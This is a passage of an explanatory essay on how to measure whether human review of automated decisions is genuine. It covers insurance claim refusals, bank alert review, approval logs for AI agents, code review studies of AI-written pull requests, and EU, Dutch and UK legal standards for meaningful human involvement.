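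Appeals have a similar gap, because most people don't appeal. Cigna estimated, in a document that ProPublica described, that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PxDx refusal. Suppose 5 per cent of 300,000 people appealed and half of them won. Cigna would have reversed 7,500 refusals, or 2.5 per cent, but those appeals wouldn't give a reliable estimate of how many of the other 285,000 refusals were wrong. People who appeal may have stronger cases than people who don't, or they may have more time. Cigna also says that a doctor's office can resubmit a refused claim with a different diagnosis code and receive payment automatically. A count of appeals would miss refusals corrected this way.

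One patient's appeal shows why the bank also has to decide what counts as an error. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill for a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. The software may well have applied its list correctly, but seven months after the test an outside reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid. A doctor who signed the refusal missed an error only if errors are judged by medical need rather than by the list, and she had little chance of catching it without the patient's file. A single successful appeal can't show how common such errors were.

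### Changes of wording and changes of decision

Many systems let reviewers edit a draft instead of accepting or rejecting it, and then report an edit rate. Suppose analysts edit 300 of 1,000 draft narratives. In 280 they only improve the wording, and in 20 they change the outcome from closing the alert to referring it. The edit rate is 30 per cent and the override rate is 2 per cent. A manager who sees only the edit rate may think the analysts challenge the software much more often than they do.

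The amount of text changed is no better guide, because an analyst can rewrite a whole paragraph and still close the alert, or reverse the recommendation by deleting the word "not". It is better to compare structured fields, such as the outcome, the amount and the person affected, before and after the review. Corrections to facts should be counted separately, because an analyst who corrects the customer's turnover but still closes the alert has probably compared the draft with the file, even though the outcome is unchanged.

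Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a format for such records. They work for a software company, and their specification is still a draft. The format stores each human change as a structured comparison between the draft and the final version, with a reason and tags. In their example, an agent drafts a reply to a customer and proposes a credit. The reviewer edits the wording, changes the credit and gives "goodwill adjustment" as the reason. A system that saved only the final text would not show whether the reviewer had changed the wording, the credit or both.

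Shahid and colleagues also want the record to distinguish a reviewer who declines to decide from one who never responds. In an ordinary log, both can appear as a case that stays open until it expires or moves to somebody else. The distinction matters because an analyst who declines a case she doesn't understand is reviewing properly, whereas nobody has reviewed an alert that times out.

Edit rates are easy to inflate, because changing a comma counts as an edit. A bank can remove most of the incentive to inflate them by separately reporting changes of outcome, corrections of fact and changes of wording.

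### Evidence opened

A log of opened files can show that a reviewer could not have caught some errors. In the stallholder's alert, the draft omitted the outgoing transfers, which appeared in the account history. An analyst who never opened that history could not have known about them unless the screen displayed them elsewhere or a colleague mentioned them. Barring those exceptions, if analysts opened the history for 30 per cent of such alerts, they could have caught the omission in at most 30 per cent.

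The log is most useful when it shows whether the analyst opened the record that could overturn the proposal. A count of opened documents is a weak measure of review, because an analyst may open six and skip the one that matters. For each type of alert, experienced investigators can name the record that most often changes the outcome, and the bank can report how often analysts opened it before accepting a proposal.

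Opening a file doesn't show that anyone read it. Analysts who know that the bank counts opened files can click through every tab in a few seconds. If a redesigned screen loads the account history automatically, the share of histories opened jumps to 100 per cent even though the analysts work as before. But if analysts opened the history for 80 per cent of closures in January and 30 per cent in June, and neither the screen nor the mix of alerts changed, then they have changed how they review. The log can't show whether they have learned which alerts are safe or have stopped checking.

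The argument over PxDx is partly about which evidence a reviewer should examine. Former Cigna employees told the reporters doctors never saw patient records. Cigna says its doctors looked at the codes, the coverage policy and the basic information on the claim. Both accounts could be true. If a log showed that a doctor had read the codes but not the patient's file, the doctor would have followed the procedure Cigna describes, but the plaintiffs would still say nobody had made an individual medical decision.

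### Reasons written

Written reasons are weak evidence when the reviewer can copy them. Day told Rucker and Armstrong that a Cigna doctor only had to paste in the refusal wording the nurse had prepared and move on to the next case. She and another former medical director said people at the company called this "click and close". Cigna said it was unaware of the term, would not tolerate the behaviour and expected independent reviews. If reviews worked as Day described, every refusal would include a full set of medical reasons that the doctor had not written.

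A bank can search for identical text across cases. If the same paragraph appears in 500 records, the analysts probably didn't write it afresh each time, but they may still have considered each case. The same sentence may correctly explain 500 insurance claims that all lack an approved diagnosis code. Varied text isn't proof of careful review either, because a language model can produce 500 differently worded explanations from the same draft.

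Reasons are more convincing when they include a true and relevant fact that was missing from the draft. For example, if the draft doesn't mention that the money left within a day for an account opened the previous month, an analyst who writes this must have found it elsewhere, and someone can check it against the account. A bank could report the share of reasons that contain such a fact, although analysts could game this too by adding irrelevant details from the file.

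Requiring reasons only for rejections also leaves the bank with a detailed record of an analyst's disagreements and almost nothing about her agreements, which include every error she missed. She could add a short note to each acceptance listing what she checked. At fifteen seconds each, the notes would take about 42 of the 480 hours the team has for 10,000 alerts. The bank might reasonably ask for notes on only a random tenth of acceptances, selected after the analyst enters her verdict so that she can't prepare for them.

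### Disagreement between reviewers

If the bank assigns alerts to analysts at random, it can compare their override rates without having any alerts reviewed twice. Suppose each of the four analysts receives 2,500 alerts, and one overrides 10 while another overrides 75. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that wide, so the two must be applying different standards or differ greatly in care or skill. The comparison doesn't show whether the first analyst is missing errors, the second is overturning good decisions, or both.

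The comparison is valid only if alerts are assigned at random. A specialist who receives the hardest cases should override more often than her colleagues, and an analyst on the night shift may see different customers.

Similar override rates are weaker evidence, because two analysts may each override 1 per cent of their alerts for different reasons. Even agreement on the same case can mislead if the second reviewer sees the first one's verdict or applies the same faulty rule. When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. A log limited to Cigna's own doctors would have recorded agreement on the case, but the outside reviewer later disagreed with both.

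The EDPS asks for a record of how often reviewers agree and a formal way of settling their disputes. A manager can easily reduce the number of disputes, for instance by letting reviewers confer first or by sending only simple cases to two people. The agreement rate is meaningful only if the bank chooses the shared cases at random and hides the first verdict from the second reviewer.

### Approvals and interruptions for AI agents

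An AI agent that carries out a task in several steps can also leave a record of human approvals. At the third of five levels in the autonomy scale that Hsu and colleagues propose, an agent stops before every material action, shows a person exactly what it would affect, and waits for approval. The bank can't claim this level if people approve by reflex. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that they do, because a person who carefully checks a very reliable agent will also approve nearly everything, so the bank also needs to measure response times or plant errors.

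A user may also stop approving individual actions and instead let the agent run, interrupting it when something looks wrong. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day. One user reviews every request and refuses 4. Another switches on automatic approval, watches the agent work and interrupts it 10 times. The second user intervenes more often, but her pre-effect coverage is close to zero because most actions take effect before she can assess them.

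The second user's ten interruptions show only that she was paying attention at those moments. She may have stopped ten mistakes, added forgotten instructions, or noticed a deleted file too late to save it. The first user's four refusals are just as ambiguous, because she may have refused good actions and approved bad ones. To compare the two users, an organisation would have to record what the agent was about to do, whether the action was reversible and whether the intervention came in time.

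The log should also distinguish actions that a person approved from those that a setting approved. If it combines them, the approval rate rises towards 100 per cent as more users switch to automatic approval, and fewer refusals may mean only that the agent is asking for approval less often. Counts of completed work are even less informative. Hsu and colleagues report that Stripe, a payments company, merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes a week after human review. The figure leaves out the changes that reviewers rejected and the time they spent on the ones they accepted.

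### Testing whether a trace predicts missed errors

A bank can test whether review times predict missed errors in its own queue. It divides the alerts that analysts accepted into those settled in under a minute and those that took longer, then has experienced investigators review a random 500 from each group blind. Suppose they find 15 missed errors among the fast acceptances and 5 among the slow ones. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.3 to 3.7, so fast acceptances do seem more likely to contain missed errors. The bank could then send more of them for a second review.

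This result would not prove that slower review prevents errors. Analysts may rush at the end of a shift but make mistakes because they are tired, in which case forcing them to wait another minute would not help. Fast acceptances may also contain fewer errors than slow ones, because analysts may settle easy alerts quickly and correctly. If fast and slow acceptances contain about the same share of errors, the bank has little reason to treat short review times as a warning in that part of the queue.

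The relationship may also disappear once the bank acts on it. Analysts who learn that acceptances under a minute attract a second review can wait until the minute has passed, and the risky alerts will move into the slower group. The bank therefore has to repeat the comparison from time to time and should keep drawing some alerts at random from both groups.

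## Code review: coverage and participation compared with later defects

A software company often learns which of its code changes were wrong, while a bank rarely learns this about its closed alerts. When a programmer proposes a change, usually as a "pull request", a colleague can read it, comment, ask for revisions and approve it before anyone merges it into the shared code. The company's systems record each change and who reviewed it. If the change contains a defect, somebody often fixes it later and records the fix. Researchers can therefore compare both review coverage and reviewers' involvement with later defects.

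The early studies examined code that people wrote, so they support conclusions about automated decisions only by analogy. A pull request is like a draft decision waiting for approval, except that its author can answer the reviewer's questions.

### Four releases of Qt, VTK and ITK

McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, studied two releases of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one each of VTK, which draws 3D graphics, and ITK, which analyses images. They also considered Android and LibreOffice, but could link only 2 per cent of Android's changes and 14 per cent of LibreOffice's to a review.

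The researchers divided each release into components, which were directories of source files. A component's coverage was the share of its changes that had a review in Gerrit, the projects' review tool. Its later defects were those that programmers fixed in the six months after the release. The researchers found these defects by searching change descriptions for a defect number alongside words such as "bug" or "fix".

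Large or frequently changed components tend to have more defects however well people review them. The researchers therefore used multiple linear regression to control for size, complexity, earlier defects, the amount and spread of recent changes, and several measures of how many people had written the code and how the work was divided. When two measures were too closely correlated to separate their effects, the researchers kept only one.

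Coverage helped significantly to explain defects in Qt 5.0.0 and VTK, but not in Qt 5.1.0 or ITK. For a typical component of Qt 5.0.0, the model predicted one defect if coverage was below 60 per cent and two if it was below 6 per cent. For VTK, it predicted one defect if coverage was below 29 per cent.

These predictions are less precise than they look. McIntosh and colleagues rounded every positive fraction up, so "two defects" means anything above one. Low coverage was also rare in Qt 5.0.0, where 98 per cent of changes had a review. Nine of the poorly covered components belonged to the QtSerialPort subsystem. Programmers had begun it before the project adopted Gerrit, in an incubation area with lax review rules. Its many defects could come from the lack of review, the experimental nature of the code, or both.

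### Defects in fully reviewed components

Many components had defects even though every change to them had a review. These percentages follow from the study's counts:

| Release | Changes reviewed | Components with full coverage | Share of these with defects | Share of other components with defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 98% | 1,201 of 1,339 | 18% | 23% |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 96% | 1,175 of 1,337 | 11% | 35% |
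| VTK 5.10.0 | 39% | 8 of 170 | 13% | 9% |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 98% | 125 of 218 | 16% | 4% |

In Qt 5.0.0, 87 per cent of the components with defects had full coverage, as did 90 per cent of all components. The first figure is therefore close to what one would expect if coverage made no difference.

The simple comparison and the regression show a benefit from review coverage in different releases. In the simple comparison, fully covered components had significantly fewer defects only in Qt 5.1.0, where the regression showed no significant effect of coverage. The less-reviewed components in that release probably also differed in ways that the regression controls for, such as having more occasional authors. In ITK, fully covered components had defects more often than the rest, but only 24 components had any defects.

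### Self-approval, haste and silence

McIntosh and colleagues could not observe the reviewers' catch rate, but they measured participation, the degree to which reviewers got involved. To keep coverage constant, they used only fully covered components, which left too few in VTK to analyse. They calculated three shares for each component:

- *Self-approved changes* are those that only their own author approved.
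- *Hastily reviewed changes* are those approved so soon after upload that the reviewer must have read more than 200 lines an hour.
- *Changes without discussion* are those approved without a comment from any other member of the team.

Components with a larger share of undiscussed changes had more defects in all three remaining releases. Self-approval was significantly associated with defects only in Qt 5.0.0, and hasty review only in Qt 5.1.0. The measure of haste misses changes that sat untouched for two days before someone skimmed them.

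The model predicted at least two defects for a typical Qt component if more than 71 per cent of its changes had no discussion. Its largest prediction was five defects, for Qt 5.0.0 components in which at least 84 per cent of changes had been approved only by their own authors.

The estimate of up to five extra defects for low participation concerns self-approved changes. The study counts these as reviewed, although McIntosh and colleagues acknowledge that essentially nobody has reviewed them. A stricter definition of coverage would count them as unreviewed, so comparing this estimate with the "up to two" extra defects for low coverage doesn't show that participation matters more. The results for undiscussed changes are better evidence that the way people review matters, and the largest prediction for those was three extra defects.

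*An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2016), by the same team, added reviewers' expertise to the analysis and found that coverage, participation and expertise were all significantly linked to later defects. One measure of expertise was the number of changes that none of the component's main authors had written or approved. A bank could similarly count the trade finance alerts that no trade finance specialist had seen.

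### A replication and the problem of confounding

In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the extended analysis on the original Qt data and then applied it to six releases of Google's Chrome browser. The review measures added almost nothing. Including them raised the share of variation in defects that the model explained from 61 to 62 per cent for Qt 5.0 and from 64 to 66 per cent for Qt 5.1.

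The results also varied between releases and projects. Hasty review dropped out of the model for Qt 5.0 but was among the strongest predictors for Qt 5.1. Discussion length mattered in Qt but not in Chrome. When Krutauz and colleagues discussed this with McIntosh, he said he did not expect review measures to explain more than traditional measures such as size and earlier defects.

They then used Bayesian networks, which show which measures remain linked once the others are known. When they pooled all the data, only earlier defects, size and the number of occasional authors were directly linked to later defects. Undiscussed changes were more common in components that had already had defects, which could explain why those components went on to have more.

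The replication seriously challenges the findings on participation, but it hardly tests coverage, because it did not measure the share of changes reviewed and Chrome required a review of every change. When Krutauz and colleagues analysed Qt alone, undiscussed changes were still directly linked to later defects. Of the components with two or more such changes, 41 per cent later had a defect, compared with 7 per cent of those with none. However, this measure is a count, so it is high for any component that programmers change often.

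Review counts can be misleading. In Chrome 39, components with at least 36 reviews had a 70 per cent chance of a later defect, compared with 18 per cent for those with fewer than ten. The reviews are unlikely to have caused the defects. A frequently changed component gets more reviews and also has more opportunities for mistakes.

Confounding means that a third factor, here the riskiness of the component, affects both the review and the outcome. It can hide the benefit of review or exaggerate it. Suppose that after a quick review a risky component has ten defects and a safe one has two, and that a careful review would prevent 40 per cent of these. A team that reviews risky components carefully and safe ones quickly will find six defects in each risky component and two in each safe one. A team that does the opposite will find ten in each risky component and an average of 1.2 in each safe one.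 Careful review is equally effective in both teams, but it looks harmful in the first and much more effective than it really is in the second.

Reviewers may look harder at code they know is fragile, or they may neglect old code that nobody wants to maintain. In several Qt components that existed only to support the previous version, more than 90 per cent of changes had no discussion. A regression corrects for such choices only to the extent that its control variables measure the code's risk of defects. A bank that compares long reviews of alerts with short ones has the same problem, but it can avoid it by choosing at random which alerts get a longer review.

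### A company that doubled its output

AI coding tools have made code review more like the review of automated decisions, because software now writes much of what the reviewer reads. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company, who opened 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 pull requests a month per active developer to 44, and the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

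The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

He and colleagues also separated substantive reviews, in which a person wrote a comment, from silent approvals. Substantive reviews fell from about 39 to 21 per cent of pull requests while silent approvals stayed near 50 per cent, so almost all the lost coverage came from reviews with comments.

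For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the shares apply to the same months, the number with a substantive review rose from 39 to about 65, even though their share fell. The number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read the code, and a comment may concern only a variable's name, so neither count measures depth directly.

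The cuts in human review did not disproportionately affect AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that people were about as likely to review those with an AI label as those without one. The labelled pull requests drew about 9 per cent more human comments after June 2025 and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to completion. The queue for substantive review never returned to its earlier speed. The company kept up by letting more changes skip substantive review, and late in the period it began approving some automatically.

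### Why a flat revert rate does not settle quality

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly, though it should have risen if weaker review had let many more bad changes through. The merge rate was also roughly flat, falling from 91 to 85 per cent, but it is a weak measure of quality because it depends on the same reviewers whose scrutiny had declined.

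He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their work soon after merging it. In the seven days after merging an AI-labelled pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging an unlabelled one. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that they were busier overall. The difference between the two increases, about half a point, was well within chance.

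These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary. A revert happens only when someone notices a fault and decides to undo the whole change, so the figure leaves out faults that a later change repairs, faults that nobody has found, and code that works but is hard to maintain. A constant share of a growing total also means more reverts. Reverts per developer rose to an estimated 1.4 times the earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.

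Bug fixes grew faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether developers were fixing old defects or new ones that AI had introduced. AI tools also write more uniform titles, which may make fixes easier to identify.

The follow-up by He and colleagues was also short. They looked for fixes within 7 or 14 days, whereas McIntosh and colleagues waited six months for defects to appear. Much of the growth in AI-written code came after November 2025, so tracking that code for six months would have required data from well beyond the end of the dataset.

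Even if quality really was stable, the reason would matter. The AI reviewers may have caught defects that people no longer caught, in which case a company needs to keep testing its AI reviewers. Or the human reviews may never have caught many defects, and the company could have saved the reviewers' time years earlier.

### Who reviews AI-written code on GitHub

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They found that 61 per cent had no review. Most of the others had only AI reviewers, leaving about 16 per cent of the total with a human reviewer.

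Much of this apparent neglect reflects differences between projects. In repositories that had pull requests of both kinds, people took part in reviewing 30 per cent of the AI-written ones and 31 per cent of the human-written ones. But about 26 per cent of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failing test, compared with 2 per cent on human-written ones. The remaining comments aren't all evaluations either, since they include "thanks" and "looks good to me". Duma and colleagues warn against treating counts of review activity as a measure of human oversight.

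Merged pull requests are more informative than unmerged ones, which need no review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests that people had produced with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. The study suggests that many of them were easy tasks, in which case light review may have been reasonable.

Other studies find more reviewer activity on AI-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five AI agents drew more comments on average than those from people, although projects merged them faster. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and co-authors of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-generated code. Coverage could still be low, because a pull request that nobody discusses produces no conversation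 to analyse, and a project can review fewer changes while spending longer on each.

Measures of attention per line have the opposite weakness. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that human comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024, for pull requests both with and without signs of AI use. Reviewers may be paying less attention, but longer changes would also lower the figure. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

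Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but they reported a similar range of checks for both. These answers don't suggest indifference, but they are self-reported, and a reviewer with twice as many pull requests may intend to make every check and still skip some.

A company could test whether the missing reviews matter by taking AI-written changes that are about to merge without human review, sending a random half to an experienced reviewer, and counting defects in both groups over the next six months. If 2 per cent of unreviewed changes later needed a fix and review halved that rate, the company would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The developers in He and colleagues' study opened about 7,000 pull requests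 a month on average, so a company with that volume could gather enough unreviewed changes within a few months.

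## What regulators, courts and auditors accept as evidence of real review

A company may have to convince a regulator, a court or an auditor that its reviews are real. It could offer evidence that a person was present, that the person could have changed the decision, or that reviewers caught wrong decisions and got them changed. Laws on automated decisions mostly require evidence that the reviewer had the power to change the decision, and rarely require evidence that reviewers catch errors.

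### Article 22 and the "token gesture"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent.

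An organisation that meets none of these exceptions has an incentive to add a nominal human reviewer to each decision. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes the joint European guidelines that forbid this. Under the guidelines, an organisation "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". They also require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data.

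The physicians in the heart-sound experiment would probably have met these conditions, yet they accepted many of the AI's wrong answers. An organisation can therefore comply with the guidelines and still have a low catch rate.

Article 22 protects each person separately, so high average coverage is no defence. Suppose an agency's software refuses 1,000 benefit claims in a month, and an officer properly examines 900 of them before the refusals take effect. Pre-effect coverage is 90 per cent, but the other 100 claimants have received solely automated decisions, and the agency needs an exception to justify each one. Checking a sample of those 100 later may reveal a fault in the software, but the refusals were still solely automated when they took effect. *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), the regulator's annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax authority,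 similarly rejects the idea that profiling becomes lawful merely because a person intervenes after the decision.

### SCHUFA and reliance on a score

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to disclose and erase data about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on that score. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases.

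Under the judgment, Article 22 can apply even when a person makes the final decision, according to a government letter published by the upper house of the Dutch parliament (Eerste Kamer, 2025). The relevant evidence is how far the outcome depends on the score, regardless of the score's accuracy. The judgment does not set a percentage for that dependence.

Suppose a lender's staff refuse 97 per cent of applicants with low scores. That rate alone doesn't show whether they are following the score or have found good reasons of their own in the files. To find out, the lender could have staff assess a random sample of the same files with the score hidden. If they still refused 95 per cent, the score would be making little difference. If they refused only 60 per cent, it would account for about 37 refusals in every 100 low-scoring applications.

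### Reviewers whom Uber could not prove

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers because it suspected them of fraud. The drivers argued that software had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team investigated such suspicions and that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this explanation in 2021.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement in its decisions was more than symbolic, and noted that Uber had not explained what qualifications those employees had. In a parallel judgment, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose how it used drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores" in automated decisions.

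The appeal judgment in the Uber drivers' case shows that a company can lose if it can offer only a description of its review procedure, even one that requires two people to agree. It does not prove that nobody examined the drivers' cases. Uber would have had a stronger case with records in which an employee cited a relevant fact that the fraud software had not supplied. Those records still would not have shown how often the team cleared drivers whom the software wrongly suspected.

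### The Dutch regulator's tests for meaningful intervention

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens revised its draft after the consultation and published the final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) summarises the guidance as a set of requirements, including continuous monitoring through measures such as override rates. The regulator's own *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) presents the guidance more modestly, as practical help with questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance.

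The draft gives a better idea of what an organisation might have to show. One of its questions is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm. In one example, software flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and the reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment. A reviewer who saw only the clocking-in times could not correct that mistake, however careful she was. In another example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers still have the formal power to approve a claim, so an investigator would need to see their instructions as well as their job descriptions.

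According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*, the draft suggests counting how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, as "a starting point for further investigation". It also recommends "mystery shopping", in which the organisation plants misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. Of the draft's suggestions, this planted-error method comes closest to testing whether review works.

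In a 2025 letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens applied these ideas to the tax authority's software for selecting tax returns for staff to check. The regulator had earlier accepted that the tax authority could use such software without a specific law, on several conditions (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). One was that a person meaningfully assesses the case before the selection has significant consequences for the taxpayer. In the 2025 letter, the regulator adds that the employee must broadly understand how the tool selects returns and be able and willing to go against it. It also warns that time pressure or a confusing system can turn a decision with a human reviewer back into a solely automated one. Review times and staffing figures can therefore be legal evidence.

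The letter requires the tax authority to be able to show that its risk-selection software helps it find more violations than random checks alone would, but doesn't require it to show that the employees who check the selected returns correct more errors than they introduce.

### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended UK provision on law enforcement, uses the same definition. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

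UK organisations lose less than EU ones if they fail the test. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, as saying that the law has moved "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A lender without meaningful reviewers can often still automate its decisions, but it must inform applicants, let them comment on and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. It therefore has less reason to claim falsely that a person was involved, though such a claim would still let it avoid these duties. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

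The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) sets out how the regulator interprets the new articles. The ICO opened a consultation on it in March, and it was still a draft in June but will inform a statutory code of practice. Its chapter *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes human involvement, which takes place while the organisation is making the decision, from human intervention, which takes place afterwards at the person's request. Neither may be "tokenistic", but only involvement keeps a decision from being solely automated. An appeals team that reverses every wrong refusal would therefore be good evidence of human intervention but no evidence of human involvement.

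Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises a 2019 post in which the ICO warned that it might treat decisions as solely automated if monitoring showed that reviewers routinely agreed with the system and could not demonstrate a genuine assessment. Requiring both conditions matters because careful reviewers of very accurate software would fail a test based on routine agreement alone.

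### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that sort job applicants or assess benefit claims. The stated aim of the oversight is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

The Act's detailed duties concern what the overseer is able to do. As far as is appropriate, she must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties requires overseers to catch a particular share of errors. Nor does anyone have to state how accurate the overseers are, although providers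 must state the accuracy of the system.

The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera to a database. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which amounts to a pre-effect coverage of 1.0.

Reviewers can comply with the rule however many mistakes they make, so its effect depends on how reliable they are and whether they make the same mistakes. In the face-recognition study, untrained reviewers caught about 80 per cent of false matches at the strictest setting. If two such reviewers erred independently, both would confirm 4 per cent of the false matches (0.2 × 0.2). If they always missed the same ones, both would confirm 20 per cent. The rule also makes it more likely that genuine matches will be rejected. If each reviewer independently rejected 44 per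 cent of those, as the simplest version of signal detection theory implied, both would confirm only about 31 per cent (0.56 × 0.56).

These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU formally adopts a standard under the Act, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. A method for testing overseers would therefore carry much more weight in such a standard than in a regulator's suggestions.

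### The EDPS checklist of May 2026

The EDPS checklist calls for more measurement than these laws do. Its roughly forty items are in two parts. The general part applies to any system whose decisions or recommendations may affect people, and covers governance, training, explanations, second reviewers, appeals and learning from failures. The other part applies where operators can suspend the system or disregard its decisions, and covers their authority and workload, screen design, audits, planted anomalies and log sampling.

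Many items describe good working conditions for operators. Operators should have "stop-the-line" authority to halt the entire system without fear of reprisal. They should rotate between tasks so that they don't fall into habits, and have "cool-down" periods when they handle high-stakes or distressing decisions. When the software changes, the institution should reconsider the oversight arrangements, because the operators' training may no longer fit.

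About a quarter of the items involve a measurement or a test. The institution should define performance indicators for oversight, such as error detection rate and override frequency, measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, and report the results to management.

The checklist does not define the error detection rate. In the main example, analysts reviewed 10,000 alerts and found 40 of the 200 errors. One institution might divide 40 by 10,000 and report 0.4 per cent, while another might divide 40 by 200 and report 20 per cent. Only the second figure is the catch rate, but both institutions could tick the box, because the item requires only that indicators exist.

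It also sets no pass marks, which is easier to defend because a single threshold for every institution would be too strict for some queues and too lenient for others. The break-even catch rate was 49 per cent in the main example but only about 7 per cent in the escalated queue. The EDPS could still have asked each institution to set its own target and justify it using the base error rate and the harm errors cause.

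The EDPS states that the checklist is not "designed to be used as a formal compliance assessment tool" and that it does not determine where the law requires human oversight. Meeting every item on the checklist helps an institution prepare for an inspection but does not prove that it has complied with the law.

### Design and operating effectiveness in auditing

Auditors separately assess the design and operation of a control, a procedure meant to prevent or detect errors. The design is effective if the control would achieve its purpose when competent people with the necessary authority carried it out as prescribed. The control operates effectively if such people do carry it out as prescribed. For example, a rule that analysts must compare every proposed alert closure with the account history may be well designed, but it does not operate effectively if analysts close alerts without opening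 the history. If they always open the history but it omits foreign transfers, the rule operates as designed, but its design is faulty.

An article on Mondaq, a site that carries legal commentary, applies this distinction to AI policies. It separates the stated control ("AI output shall be subject to human review") from the mechanism that makes it work and from the evidence that it worked. It lists eight things to check: the trigger, the actor, the information, the authority, the timing, the evidence, the response and the feedback. The trigger is easy to overlook. If a policy requires extra review of high-risk uses but nobody has a reliable way to identify them, the control covers only the uses somebody happens to notice. The article also points out that an organisation can document an ineffective process in great detail.

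The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, issued guidance on management review controls in Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11 (2013). In these controls, a manager compares figures with what she expected and investigates the differences. According to the alert, checking whether someone signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself about the control's effectiveness". An auditor should find out how the manager identified differences worth investigating, what she did about them and whether the company corrected any errors.

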